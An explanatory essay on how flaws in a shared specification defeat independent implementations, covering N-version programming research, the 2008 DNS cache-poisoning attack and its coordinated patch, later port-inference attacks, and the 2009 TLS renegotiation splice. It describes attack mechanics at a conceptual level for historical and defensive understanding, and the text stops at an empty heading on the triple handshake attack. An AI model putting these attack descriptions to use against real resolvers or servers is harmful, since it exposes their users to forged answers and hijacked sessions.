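# Specification-level flaws that defeat implementation diversity

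## How implementation diversity is meant to protect, and what a flaw in the specification does to it

A specification is the document or agreed design that defines how a protocol or system must behave, including which messages a program may send, what each field in them means, and how the program must respond. A program or device that meets every requirement in the specification is a conforming implementation. Two conforming implementations should work together even if their developers have never met, and most of the internet depends on this. Browsers, mail servers and routers from rival companies exchange data because their makers worked from the same published standards.

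Implementation diversity, which means having several independently written implementations, protects against programming mistakes. If every web server ran the same program, a coding error in it would expose every website. With four programs in use, one team's error exposes only the sites that run its program. This works only as long as the teams make different mistakes. A common-mode failure occurs when one shared cause makes several supposedly independent components fail at once, and all the teams share the specification. If it requires an unsafe step or omits a check needed for safety, every team can work carefully and still ship the same weakness. A specification-level flaw is a weakness that comes from what the specification requires, permits or leaves out, rather than from a coding mistake. In 2008, for instance, many vendors had to patch their Domain Name System (DNS) software, which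 turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, at the same time because they had all followed the same weak rules for recognising a genuine reply.

### Voting among versions

The most formal use of diversity is N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed in 1978. N teams each write a complete program from the same specification without talking to one another. The programs run on the same inputs, and a component called the voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority result, so a mistake in only one program does no harm.

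Writing a program several times is expensive, so the technique stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering. Airbus put two separately written programs on different microprocessors to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs' outputs differed. Language models have recently made extra versions cheaper to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the idea again.

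The case for voting rests on a short calculation. Suppose three programs each fail on a random input with probability p, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two fail, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three fail, with probability p³, which gives a total of 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1 in 10,000, that is about 3 in 100 million, so the voting system fails about 3,300 times less often than a single program.

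If all three programs also share one flaw that 1 input in 100,000 triggers, the vote on those inputs is unanimous and wrong. The majority then fails on about 1 input in 100,000, some 330 times more often than the formula predicts. The shared flaw affects a tenth as many inputs as each team's own mistakes, but it causes nearly all the remaining failures. Using five programs with the same flaw would cut the rate of failures from independent mistakes to about 1 in 100 billion, but the total would stay at about 1 in 100,000.

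The calculation assumes that inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker on a network who knows the triggering input can send it every time, however rare it is in normal traffic. Programs that face such attackers also usually run without a voter. A person browsing the web runs one browser, so diversity can only limit how many people a given mistake reaches. A coding error in a program with a fifth of the users exposes only that fifth, while a flaw that the standard requires exposes everyone whose program conforms.

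### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

Even when the specification has no flaw, independently developed programs can't be expected to fail independently. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why with a simple model. Each team's program is a random draw from the population of programs that competent teams might write from a given specification, and "independent development" means that the draws are independent. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of that population that gets x wrong, which measures how hard x is.

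Take two such programs and fix the input. Each fails with probability θ(x), knowing that one has failed is no information about the other, and both fail with probability θ(x)². In operation, though, the input is random too, so the probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all the inputs the system will meet:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average failure probability of a single program, and its square is the probability that two programs both fail, assuming independence. The variance term is the error in that assumption. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input was probably a difficult one, so the other program is more likely to have failed on it too.

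*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) works through a toy case with five possible inputs and four possible programs. One input makes up 99 per cent of the traffic, and every program handles it correctly. The other four are rare, and a randomly chosen program gets them wrong with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.7. A single program then fails on 0.58 per cent of inputs on average. Assuming independent failures, two programs would both fail on 0.0034 per cent of inputs, the square of that figure. The true figure is 0.37 per cent, about 110 times higher, so adding a second program still helps, but far less than the independence assumption suggests.

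Eckhardt and Lee also found that as versions are added, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right on any input that fewer than half of all programs get wrong, and almost certain to be wrong on any input that more than half get wrong. The inputs that most programs get wrong therefore set a floor under the failure rate, and in some cases adding versions makes the system worse. In one of their illustrations, with an average failure probability of 2 in 10,000, the system needs seventeen versions to get below one failure in a billion, whereas the formula that assumes independent failures gives five. They had no field data on θ and chose the distributions for these illustrations themselves, so the general pattern is more reliable than the particular numbers.

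A flaw that the specification requires is the limiting case, θ(x) = 1. Every conforming program fails on x, so the vote fails with certainty for any N. Failure here must be judged against what the system's users need, because a program that obeys the specification is correct by the specification's own standard, which would make θ(x) 0. Software can meet a specification and still fail badly in use. As De Florio and Blondia (2008) recount in *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance*, the builders of the Ariane 5 rocket reused thoroughly tested software that met the specification of Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew under different conditions, and the loss came to about 370 million euros.

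Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, made a stronger case for diversity than Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model, in which differences between versions arise by chance. A project manager can instead force differences by having one team use method A and the other method B, such as different programming languages or testing routines. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the probability of a joint failure is E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). If the inputs that are hard under A are also hard under B, the covariance is positive and the programs tend to fail together. If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than independent programs would. Airbus used forced diversity for the flight control software of the A320. It is hard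 to know in advance how much a real choice of methods will lower the covariance, because nobody can measure θ without a large number of finished programs.

Forced diversity does not protect against a required flaw. Both θ_A and θ_B equal 1 on the triggering inputs, so the programs fail together at least as often as those inputs occur, whatever languages or tools the teams use. Only diverse specifications would help. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written independently in a formal language and checked them against each other mathematically before anyone wrote code. This approach can work for a flight computer but mostly not for the two ends of a network connection, because programs that follow different rules cannot interpret each other's messages.

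### The 1986 experiment

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, ran the best-known test of independence. Their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports on 27 versions of one program, nine written by students at Virginia and eighteen by students at Irvine. The program, based on a task from an aerospace company, reads simulated radar echoes, evaluates fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students wrote in Pascal, were told not to discuss the work, and received fifteen sample inputs with answers. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs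 and compared every output with that of a 28th, heavily tested "gold" program.

The individual programs were reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, and a value above 2.33 is enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

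About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in pure mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when the machine rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero at one of the points but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved versions from both universities, which is evidence against shared teaching as the cause.

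Voting improved reliability, but by much less than the majority formula gives. Knight and Leveson later reported an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for groups of three, an improvement of about seventeen times. The formula with p = 0.0007 gives an improvement of more than 450 times. Littlewood and colleagues read the experiment as fairly good news for diversity, but they caution that these are averages and that some of the three-version systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

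Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment for years. They called the development process casual and the programmers classroom programmers. They thought 200 acceptance tests were too few and the problem was too small, with a six-page specification against 64 pages in their own later study at UCLA. In that study, six teams using six languages removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that the students had done their own testing before the 200 acceptance tests. They also argued that the UCLA group should have counted how often programs failed on the same input, which is what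 defeats a vote, rather than how many faults were identical. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, had made programs fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on independence. Their critics had not tested for it in the UCLA study. A NASA-led group that included Kelly did test for it, using 20 versions and 921,000 inputs, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and according to Knight and Leveson it reached the same conclusion as theirs. They did not claim to have settled the broader question of whether diversity is worthwhile, which stayed open. They said that N-version programming might well work, but that engineers should not calculate its reliability as though failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental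 Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the level of reliability required in civil aviation, about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 2026 researchers repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students.

In this dispute, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the 64-page UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, and that it left the teams little room to differ. Any decision fixed in the specification will be right or wrong in all the versions at once. Network standards must fix many such decisions because the programs have to agree on every message they exchange.

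The experiment did not measure specification flaws. Knight and Leveson considered whether their requirements document had caused the common faults and concluded that it had not, because they had rewritten it after an earlier project exposed its ambiguities. They were probably right about the faults they found. But the gold program followed the same requirements as the other 27. If those requirements had been wrong somewhere, all 28 programs would have agreed and the result would have been recorded as a success.

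### Agreement raises no alarm

The same difficulty affects every safeguard that compares outputs. The A310's flap computers disconnected when they disagreed, and the Gothenburg signals turned red when their programs disagreed. Neither system would have reacted to a specification flaw that made both programs give the same wrong answer. Joseph had objected that a vote produces a wrong result only when the errors are similar, and that Knight and Leveson were too strict in counting every case where a majority failed. A flaw that the specification requires counts as a failure even under Joseph's narrower criterion, because the wrong outputs are identical.

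Comparison is also a popular way of testing. Some advocates of dual programming proposed running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and treating matching outputs as correct, which saves working out the right answers by hand. Knight and Leveson note that two early experiments did this and so could have missed any common error. Compiler testers similarly feed one program to several compilers and look for results that differ. This method would miss a bug that all the compilers shared, a problem that a reader of *Independence in N-Version Programming*, on Regehr's blog, asked about.

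Ambiguity is one kind of specification flaw that comparison does catch. If two teams read an ambiguous passage differently, their programs will disagree on some input, and somebody may trace the disagreement back to the passage. Writing for several teams can also improve a specification before any code exists, because the teams ask questions. Boeing, however, decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software engineers and system engineers that it relied on to find errors in the requirements. Strict separation of teams may therefore make some specification flaws harder to find.

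### Where shared flaws come from

Specification-level flaws have at least five sources, and they call for different repairs.

1. The specification requires a behaviour that is unsafe or unworkable. The address field in the original Internet Protocol is a mild example. It was too small, every conforming implementation inherited the shortage, and the remedy was a new version of the protocol, IPv6.
2. A protection that the system needs is missing from the specification, or the specification makes it optional. Teams short of time or processing power then leave it out.
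3. The text is ambiguous. Each of two programs has a fair claim to conform, and the danger appears when they meet, for example when a firewall reads a message one way and the server behind it reads the same message another way.
4. The rules assume conduct that participants have no incentive to follow. A system may depend on its members announcing their results promptly, while a member who holds them back earns more.
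5. Designers share a convention that nobody wrote into the specification. They all adopt it because it is fast or because everyone learned it from the same textbooks.

People argue about whether a given flaw belongs to the standard or to careless programmers. We can settle much of that argument by asking whether an implementation that followed the specification exactly would be vulnerable necessarily, by default, or not at all.

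If the answer is "necessarily", θ(x) = 1 for conforming programs, and teams can avoid the failure only by changing the specification or departing from it. If it is "by default", a team that does the minimum is exposed, but the specification leaves room for a safe implementation. Some teams may have built one, so diversity keeps part of its value. If it is "not at all", the flaw is a coding mistake, however many teams made it. The straight-line fault in the 1986 experiment is an example. The specification required programs to determine whether three points lie on a line, and a program that omitted the 180-degree case did not meet that requirement.

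The question needs some care with the last three sources. Programs can obey an ambiguous text in different ways, so one has to ask about pairs of programs rather than each program alone. Where the flaw lies in the incentives, the attacker disobeys the specification and the participants who obey it are the victims, so a perfectly conforming program can be exposed. For an unwritten convention, the answer is usually "by default", since the specification never required it. That answer can understate the flaw, because if every designer follows the convention, θ(x) is close to 1 in the products people can buy, even though the specification would have allowed 0.

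## DNS cache poisoning in 2008 and the patch agreed by many vendors

A computer that needs the address of a website usually sends the name to a resolver, a server run by an internet provider or an employer. If the resolver does not have the answer, it queries the domain's authoritative nameserver, which holds the official records. It then caches the answer for a period chosen by the domain's owner, called the time to live, and gives the same answer to anyone else who asks for that name. In cache poisoning, an attacker gets a false answer into the cache, and the resolver directs all users who look up that name to the wrong server until the entry expires.

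### How a resolver recognises a genuine reply

DNS queries mostly travel over UDP, a protocol that sends data without first setting up a connection, so anyone can send a resolver a packet with a forged return address. Hubert and van Mook (2009), in *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers*, list four conditions that a reply must meet. It must repeat the question, carry the query's ID number, come from the address the resolver queried, and arrive at the address and port from which the query left. (A port is a number that tells a computer which program a packet is for.) The resolver accepts the first reply that meets all four conditions and ignores later ones, including the genuine reply.

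A blind attacker can send packets to the resolver but cannot see its traffic, so he has to guess any details of a query that he cannot work out. He knows the question, because he can prompt the resolver to send it. The nameservers' addresses are public, and a domain usually has only two or three. In 2008, most resolvers picked a port when they started up and used it for every query, so an attacker could learn it by making the resolver query a server of his own. That left the ID, a 16-bit field with 65,536 possible values. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports of security flaws to vendors, stated in its public notice *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008) that an attacker needs 32,768 attempts on average if the ID is properly random.

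Caching made this weak protection take longer to defeat. The forged reply has to arrive before the genuine one, which typically arrives within about 100 milliseconds. If the attacker fails, the resolver caches the genuine answer and sends no more queries for that name until the time to live runs out, often days later. Dan Kaminsky, the security researcher who found the faster attack, compared this to a lottery that allows one entry a day. In Duo's *The Great DNS Vulnerability of 2008 by Dan Kaminsky*, he puts the wait for a win at 87 years.

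That figure assumes one guess a day. An attacker who landed 100 forged replies in each race would have an even chance after about 454 days. Some domains were much easier targets. In a calculation that seems to date from 2006, Hubert and van Mook considered a domain with a time to live of five minutes. They estimated that an hour of forged traffic at 4 megabits per second would give an even chance if the attacker could also make the genuine reply take a full second. Specialists therefore knew that the ID was too short, and Kaminsky then found a way to remove the wait between races.

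### Kaminsky's method

The attacker has the resolver look up a name that does not exist, such as x1.example.com. Nobody has looked it up before, so the resolver has no cached answer and must query the nameserver for example.com. The attacker immediately sends a burst of forged replies with different IDs. If the genuine reply arrives first, the resolver caches only the fact that x1.example.com does not exist, and the attacker tries x2.example.com right away.

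A false address for x317.example.com would be worthless, since no one visits it. The attack instead relies on two other parts of a DNS reply: the authority section, which names the servers responsible for a domain, and the additional section, which can give those servers' addresses. The forged reply uses both, naming a nameserver for example.com in the first and supplying the attacker's own address for it in the second. Sid Faber, who worked at CERT, identifies the additional records as the payload in *Responsible Disclosure* (2008), while Dagon, Antonakakis and colleagues stress the authority section in *Recursive DNS Architectures and Vulnerability Implications*.

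Resolvers already had a defence called the bailiwick check, which discards records outside the queried domain, so a reply about example.com cannot change the entry for google.com. Kaminsky's false record passes the check because the random name and the nameserver belong to the same domain. Once the resolver accepts one forged reply, it sends its queries for every name under example.com to the attacker's machine.

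The arithmetic is short. If f forged replies arrive in each race and the secret has S possible values, the probability of winning at least one of n races is

1 − (1 − f/S)ⁿ

With f = 100 and S = 2¹⁶, the attacker wins about one race in 655 and has an even chance of success after about 454 races. At ten races a second, that takes 45 seconds and less than one megabit per second of forged traffic. Kaminsky put the attack's duration at about ten seconds.

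If the resolver also picks a random port for each query from about 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possibilities, the secret has 2³⁰ values. The attacker then needs about 7.4 million races for an even chance of success, which takes more than eight days at the same rate. A resolver that uses nearly every port above 1023 has close to 2³² combinations. These figures assume that the attacker knows which nameserver will reply; if two or three could reply, the work doubles or triples.

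### Who was vulnerable

The patch came out on 8 July 2008. At that day's press briefing, Kaminsky said that with a design flaw "the same bug will show up in vendor after vendor after vendor", and that this one had affected "everybody" (Prince, 2008, *DNS Flaw Leaves Major Internet Security Hole*). In Duo's retelling, he allows one exception, the nameserver written by the mathematician and cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein.

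The CERT/CC notice lists 91 vendors, with 37 affected, ten not affected and the rest unknown. Many of the affected vendors, including IBM, Sun, Red Hat, FreeBSD, F5 and Infoblox, were shipping the same resolver, BIND, which the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC) maintains, so the 37 entries are not 37 independent failures. Microsoft and Nominum had their own software and were also vulnerable, which is better evidence of a shared cause. Some of the ten unaffected vendors had not built a resolver.

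Five entries on the list escaped because their developers had designed them to randomise their ports: Bernstein's djbdns, PowerDNS, Unbound, MaraDNS and OpenDNS. PowerDNS dated this protection to version 3.0, released in April 2006. SUSE, which distributed PowerDNS with its version of Linux, dated it to an update of May 2008, but both dates are before the public patch.

Bernstein had adopted random ports long before any other vendor. He writes that he put them into the first release of dnscache, the resolver in djbdns, in December 1999. In a message to the Bugtraq security mailing list, Bernstein (2000) argued that unpredictable IDs and ports made large-scale blind forgery "vastly more expensive". In the same message, he called cache poisoning a solved problem because modern caches discarded records outside the bailiwick. He was right about the ports, but Kaminsky's false record would pass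 that check.

The disagreement with BIND's developers was open by July 2001, when Bernstein (2001) complained in *BIND's vulnerability to packet forgery* that BIND did not randomise its ports. Jim Reid, whom Bernstein identifies as an employee of the BIND company, replied in the same thread that neither random IDs nor random ports were "a significant improvement", because anyone who saw the query leave the server could read both numbers and easily forge a reply. Bernstein responded with a table of how many forged packets an attacker would need. An attacker who could watch the traffic needed only one in every case, as Reid had said, but a blind attacker needed 65,536 against BIND and 4,227,727,360 against djbdns. Bernstein argued that most attackers on the internet were blind.

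Reid's objection to random ports applies to a different attacker from the one Kaminsky later described, and BIND adopted random ports in 2008. Another, more practical objection was that random ports caused problems for firewalls configured to expect DNS traffic from a fixed port.

By the test in the previous section, a resolver that followed the standard was vulnerable to the fast attack by default. The standard fixed the ID at 16 bits and let implementers choose the port without requiring it to be unpredictable. This flaw falls under missing protection, one of the five sources of shared flaws. Diversity still helped users of the five unaffected resolvers, who were much safer, but they were a minority.

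The resolvers that escaped had other weaknesses. Dagon and colleagues found that dnscache would send several identical queries at once if several people requested the same name. With 200 queries waiting, each forged reply has 200 chances to match, which cuts the number of races an attacker needs by a factor of about 200. The researchers calculated that an attacker could poison some configurations of dnscache in hours or minutes, and they worked with its developer community on a patch. Many other resolvers already prevented this attack, known as the birthday attack, by suppressing duplicate queries.

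### The coordinated patch

Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected vendors about a flaw in private, so that fixes are ready before the details are public. Faber recounts the 2008 disclosure from CERT's side. A small group learned of the flaw on 19 March 2008. On 31 March, 16 people met at Microsoft's headquarters and agreed to use random ports as the remedy and to release the patches simultaneously. CERT then wrote to vendors in two rounds. It first asked who had an independent DNS implementation, without giving details, and then sent the technical explanation and the timetable. CERT contacted about 150 vendors in all.

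The secret held for 14 weeks, until the vendors released their patches on 8 July. Random ports also helped conceal Kaminsky's trick, since they make every kind of blind forgery harder. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public and planned to explain the attack at the Black Hat conference on 7 August, which would have given administrators 30 days to patch.

The details stayed secret for 13 days after the patch was released. On 21 July a researcher guessed the method on his blog, and Matasano, a security company, confirmed it in a post that it had prepared in advance and soon withdrew. Working exploit code was public on 23 July. The timeline from DNS-OARC, an organisation of DNS operators and researchers, agrees with Faber's on these dates and on 30 July for the first reported victim, an AT&T nameserver. That poisoning also affected the author of the first public exploit.

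Faber used network traffic to measure how quickly people patched. Among home users' machines, 70 per cent were vulnerable at the start and 47 per cent after the first weekend. That share fell little in the second week, and patching was over within a month. Among servers, 62 per cent were vulnerable at the start. The figure fell by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 in each week after that. When patching tailed off after a month, 25 per cent of servers were still vulnerable.

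Faber concluded from this that the process had worked, that the long private phase had added little risk, and that 30 days between patch and disclosure would have been enough. He was assessing his own organisation's work, and his judgement that 30 days was enough seems generous when a quarter of servers were still unpatched after a month. However, without the private phase the attack would have become public before any BIND or Microsoft patch existed, which supports his view that the process worked.

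Dagon and colleagues later probed 900,000 open resolvers, which answer queries from anyone, and found that 57 per cent still used the same port every time. They also looked for false records for the 500 most popular domain names and, in the first two weeks of August, found 11,050 for the bank Washington Mutual and 944 for Amazon. They could not automatically attribute the poisonings to Kaminsky's method, but successful attacks rose sharply after the exploit tools came out, and some attackers left the tools' default addresses unchanged.

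### Why the flaw remained, and what the standard now requires

Kaminsky acknowledged that the vendors had not repaired DNS. They had used the port number, which exists for another purpose, to lengthen the ID an attacker must guess. A patient attacker with enough bandwidth can still poison the cache, and one successful attack on a resolver with random ports took ten hours on a gigabit connection. An attacker who can watch the traffic can read the port and ID instead of guessing them.

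Home routers and firewalls often rewrite the port on outgoing packets so that several machines can share one address. If a router assigns ports in sequence, they become predictable again, and the resolver behind it loses the protection of the patch. Faber estimated that this affected 5 to 10 per cent of the machines he measured.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the DNS standards, was already working on a draft about forged replies when the patch came out. Bert Hubert, who had written PowerDNS, co-wrote the draft. The Internet Engineering Steering Group approved it in December 2008 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2008), and it was published the next month as RFC 5452 (Hubert and van Mook). RFC 5452 requires a resolver to check replies against every detail of the query, to use the full range of IDs unpredictably, and to send queries from unpredictable ports across as wide a range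 as practicable. A resolver with one fixed port therefore conformed to the standards in 2008 but not to RFC 5452. A blind attacker can still use the slow attack against a resolver that follows RFC 5452 carefully, so conforming resolvers are necessarily vulnerable to that attack.

Under DNSSEC, a set of extensions to DNS, the owner of a domain signs its records with a private key. The resolver checks the signature against a public key authenticated through the parent domain, in a chain that leads up to the root of the DNS. It rejects a forged reply without a valid signature, even if the reply has the right ID and port. ISC and NLnet Labs, which makes Unbound, told CERT/CC in 2008 that only DNSSEC would fully solve the problem. But DNSSEC works only if the domain's owner signs the records and the resolver's operator checks them, so an operator can't use it to protect lookups of unsigned domains.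 DNSSEC's rules also turned out to contain a denial-of-service flaw, KeyTrap, that implementations shared.

### Later attacks on the port defence

Random ports help only if the attacker has to guess the port and the ID together. In 2020 Man, Qian and colleagues showed how to find them one at a time, in an attack called SAD DNS. An operating system normally returns an error message when a packet arrives at a closed port, and it limits how many it sends per second. Several systems applied a single limit across all recipients. The attacker sends a batch of probes that appear to come from the nameserver, then one more from his own address. If he gets no error message, the batch has used up the limit, so all its ports were closed. If he gets one, some port in the batch was open, and he can narrow down which.

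Once the attacker has the port, he needs only the ID. Because he can search for them separately, about 131,000 packets can be enough, instead of more than four billion. Man and colleagues correctly attribute the attack to flaws in the software stack. The DNS standard did not require a predictable limit shared by all recipients, and Linux's developers closed the leak by varying the limit at random. The implementation bug was outside the resolver, and it weakened resolvers whose own code was correct.

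In October 2025 the maintainers of BIND and Unbound fixed further poisoning flaws. One affected only BIND, which had chosen its ports and IDs with a weak random-number generator, so an attacker could predict both. This was an implementation bug, since RFC 5452 already required unpredictable values, and the fix restored that defence. The other flaw affected both programs, which too readily cached unrequested records that arrived with an otherwise acceptable reply, much as in Kaminsky's attack. Both maintainers treated it as a bug in their own software and tightened their checks. It is less clearly an implementation bug, because the DNS standards leave resolvers some freedom over which extra records to keep, and two independent teams had used that freedom in similar ways.

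### Whether many vendors can still keep a secret

Katie Moussouris, who was at Microsoft in 2008, helped Kaminsky assemble the group. Her *PHP2Shell* (October 2026) compares the case with a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. The security company Calif found the first with OpenAI's tools and reported it on 11 August. Another company, Wiz, followed on 24 August, and OpenAI sent further ways to exploit the flaw on 18 September. Moussouris argues that each new finder is another party to the embargo and raises the odds of a leak. Someone outside the group may not need a leak, because, as she puts it, "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands". Dan Lorenc, the chief executive of Chainguard, which distributes secured software packages, said that after a researcher mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, his team found the same bugs that night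 with an AI model.

PHP2Shell is a defect in one widely used program, not in a protocol. According to Tom's Hardware, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), when a PHP process runs out of memory, the engine can jump to its clean-up code and leave behind half-built data, which that code then treats as complete. One team could write the fix and the other parties only had to package and install it, whereas in 2008 each independent resolver team had to write its own.

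The embargo failed at the end. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers leaked, the PHP project brought the release forward by a day, and Calif posted a video of its exploit by mistake. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, the first scanning tool named after the flaws appeared at 03:59 UTC on 21 October, ten hours before the release. Chainguard published fixed software at 07:41, using a patch it had received under embargo. Lorenc said attacks had already begun, while the PHP Foundation said it had found no working public exploit and called the early release a unilateral breach. TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* reports that Amazon Web Services saw exploitation attempts four days before the patch was due, which would mean the first leak happened even earlier.

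The damage was smaller than the confusion suggested. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attack attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. This was mainly because the flaws proved hard to exploit on real servers, rather than because of the embargo.

Embargoes also fail for reasons other than AI tools. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, lists several that broke in earlier years, including those for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws and the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* blames participants who raced to publish first, and argues that the process works when participants follow it. Akamai sells protection against such attacks and benefits from early notice, but the PHP timeline partly supports its argument. About ten weeks passed between the first report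 and the leak, which was enough time to prepare patches for every supported version.

The quiet period after a patch now looks much harder to preserve. In 2008 it lasted 13 days and depended on a community small enough for Kaminsky to ask for silence. In 2026 secrecy ended before the patch was released. A flaw in a shared standard is harder to keep secret because more independent teams have to know about it in advance, and anyone who hears which standard is at fault can start looking for the flaw in its published text.

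## TLS renegotiation, the triple handshake attack and the formal analysis of TLS 1.3

If a poisoned DNS cache sends a browser to the wrong server, the browser should still raise a warning if the address begins with https. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind those addresses, encrypts the connection and makes the server prove its identity. The designers of TLS and its predecessor, SSL, had to assume a man in the middle, an attacker who can read, alter and inject messages between the two parties. Several teams have written TLS software independently, but in 2009 and 2014 researchers found attacks that worked against most of it, because the gaps were in the standard.

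### Handshakes, resumption and renegotiation

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two parties authenticate each other and agree on keys. In versions up to TLS 1.2, the handshake commonly runs as follows.

1. The client sends a hello message with a random number and a list of the algorithms it supports.
2. The server replies with its own random number, its choice of algorithms and a certificate, which links its name to a public key.
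3. The client picks a random value, the pre-master secret, and sends it encrypted with that public key.
4. Both sides compute a master secret from the pre-master secret and the two random numbers, and derive the encryption keys from it.
5. Each side sends a Finished message with a check value, computed from the master secret and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the handshake messages so far. If someone has altered a message on the way, the check values will not match.

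Usually only the server has a certificate. The user logs in afterwards with a password, or the browser sends a cookie, a token that the website issued at an earlier login. A server can also require a certificate from the client.

Two parties that have completed a handshake can save time later by resuming the session. The client opens a new connection, and both sides reuse the old master secret and skip the certificate exchange. They can also renegotiate, which means running a new handshake inside a connection that is already encrypted. The Apache web server renegotiates when a visitor requests a protected directory, so that it asks for a client certificate only when it needs one.

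### The 2009 attack

Marsh Ray of the security company PhoneFactor found that an attacker could pass off a victim's first handshake as a renegotiation of the attacker's own connection. Cox (2009) announced the vulnerability to a security mailing list on 5 November 2009, in *CVE-2009-3555 for TLS renegotiation MITM attacks*, and called it a flaw in the protocol.

Suppose a victim's browser tries to connect to a bank's server. The attacker holds back the browser's hello message, opens his own TLS connection to the server and sends the beginning of a request. He then forwards the victim's handshake messages through his encrypted connection. The browser processes the exchange as a first handshake, while the server processes it as a renegotiation. The browser and the server now share new keys that the attacker doesn't know, so he can't read what follows. But the server treats everything sent on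 the connection, including the attacker's unfinished request, as coming from the victim.

Zoller (2009), in *TLS & SSLv3 renegotiation vulnerability*, gives an example with an imaginary banking site. The attacker sends a request to pay 1,000 into his account, followed by the start of a made-up header, "Ignore-what-comes-now", with no line break after it. The first line of the victim's request joins that header, and the server ignores it. The victim's cookie arrives on the next line, so the server receives a payment request with a valid login. Zoller also describes a theoretical attack on email, in which the attacker begins a message to himself and leaves it unfinished. The victim's mail program then sends its login commands, including the password, and the server delivers them to the attacker as the text of the message.

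Rescorla, Ray and colleagues (2010), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension*, attribute the attack to a missing link between the two handshakes. The second is encrypted with keys from the first, but nothing in its contents depends on the first. In the attack, both handshakes completed correctly, every check value matched, and no program violated the protocol.

Rescorla and colleagues point out that many TLS libraries hand over incoming data as one continuous stream, so an application may be unable to tell which bytes arrived before the renegotiation. Zoller raises the possibility of blaming the web server for joining two sessions into one request, but this seems unfair to its developers.

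### Who was exposed, and the repair

Zoller lists OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Microsoft's IIS web server, which use separately written TLS code, as vulnerable. In *MS10-049*, a technical note on its patch, Microsoft states that the flaw affected all vendors' implementations. Some products were less exposed because of how they used TLS. IIS 6 and 7 did not let clients start a renegotiation, and they started one themselves only in a non-default configuration. According to its developers, OpenVPN was unaffected because it did not rely on OpenSSL's session handling.

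TLS allows a server to decline renegotiation, so a server that always declined conformed to the standard and was safe from this attack. If a server accepted renegotiation, the standard gave it no way to tell the victim's handshake from one the attacker had started. Even a carefully written client could not detect the splice from the handshake, because its own handshake looked like a normal first one.

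Bortzmeyer (2010) observed in *RFC 5746* that the repair had to change the protocol itself. The standard RFC 5746, by Rescorla and colleagues, makes each new handshake on a connection carry check values from the previous one. A renegotiating client puts the check value from its last Finished message into its hello, and the server answers with both sides' values. The field is empty in a first handshake. During the attack, the victim's browser sends an empty field because it is making its first handshake. The server requires the attacker's check value, so it aborts the handshake.

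The fix had to work between rival products, so Microsoft cooperated with other vendors through an industry consortium, ICASI, and in the TLS working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). People from PhoneFactor, Microsoft and the consultancy RTFM wrote RFC 5746. The IETF had approved the text by early January 2010, about two months after the flaw became public, according to the document history of IETF's *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension*.

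Deployment was awkward because some servers broke off the handshake when they saw hello fields they did not understand, although the older standards told them to ignore such fields. RFC 5746 therefore lets a client signal its support through a dummy entry in its list of algorithms, which old servers reliably ignored. A client also couldn't tell whether a server without the extension was vulnerable or simply refused to renegotiate. Rescorla and colleagues concede that no client could both guarantee security and stay fully compatible during the transition. Microsoft's update put compatibility first by default but let administrators switch on a strict mode.

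### The triple handshake attack

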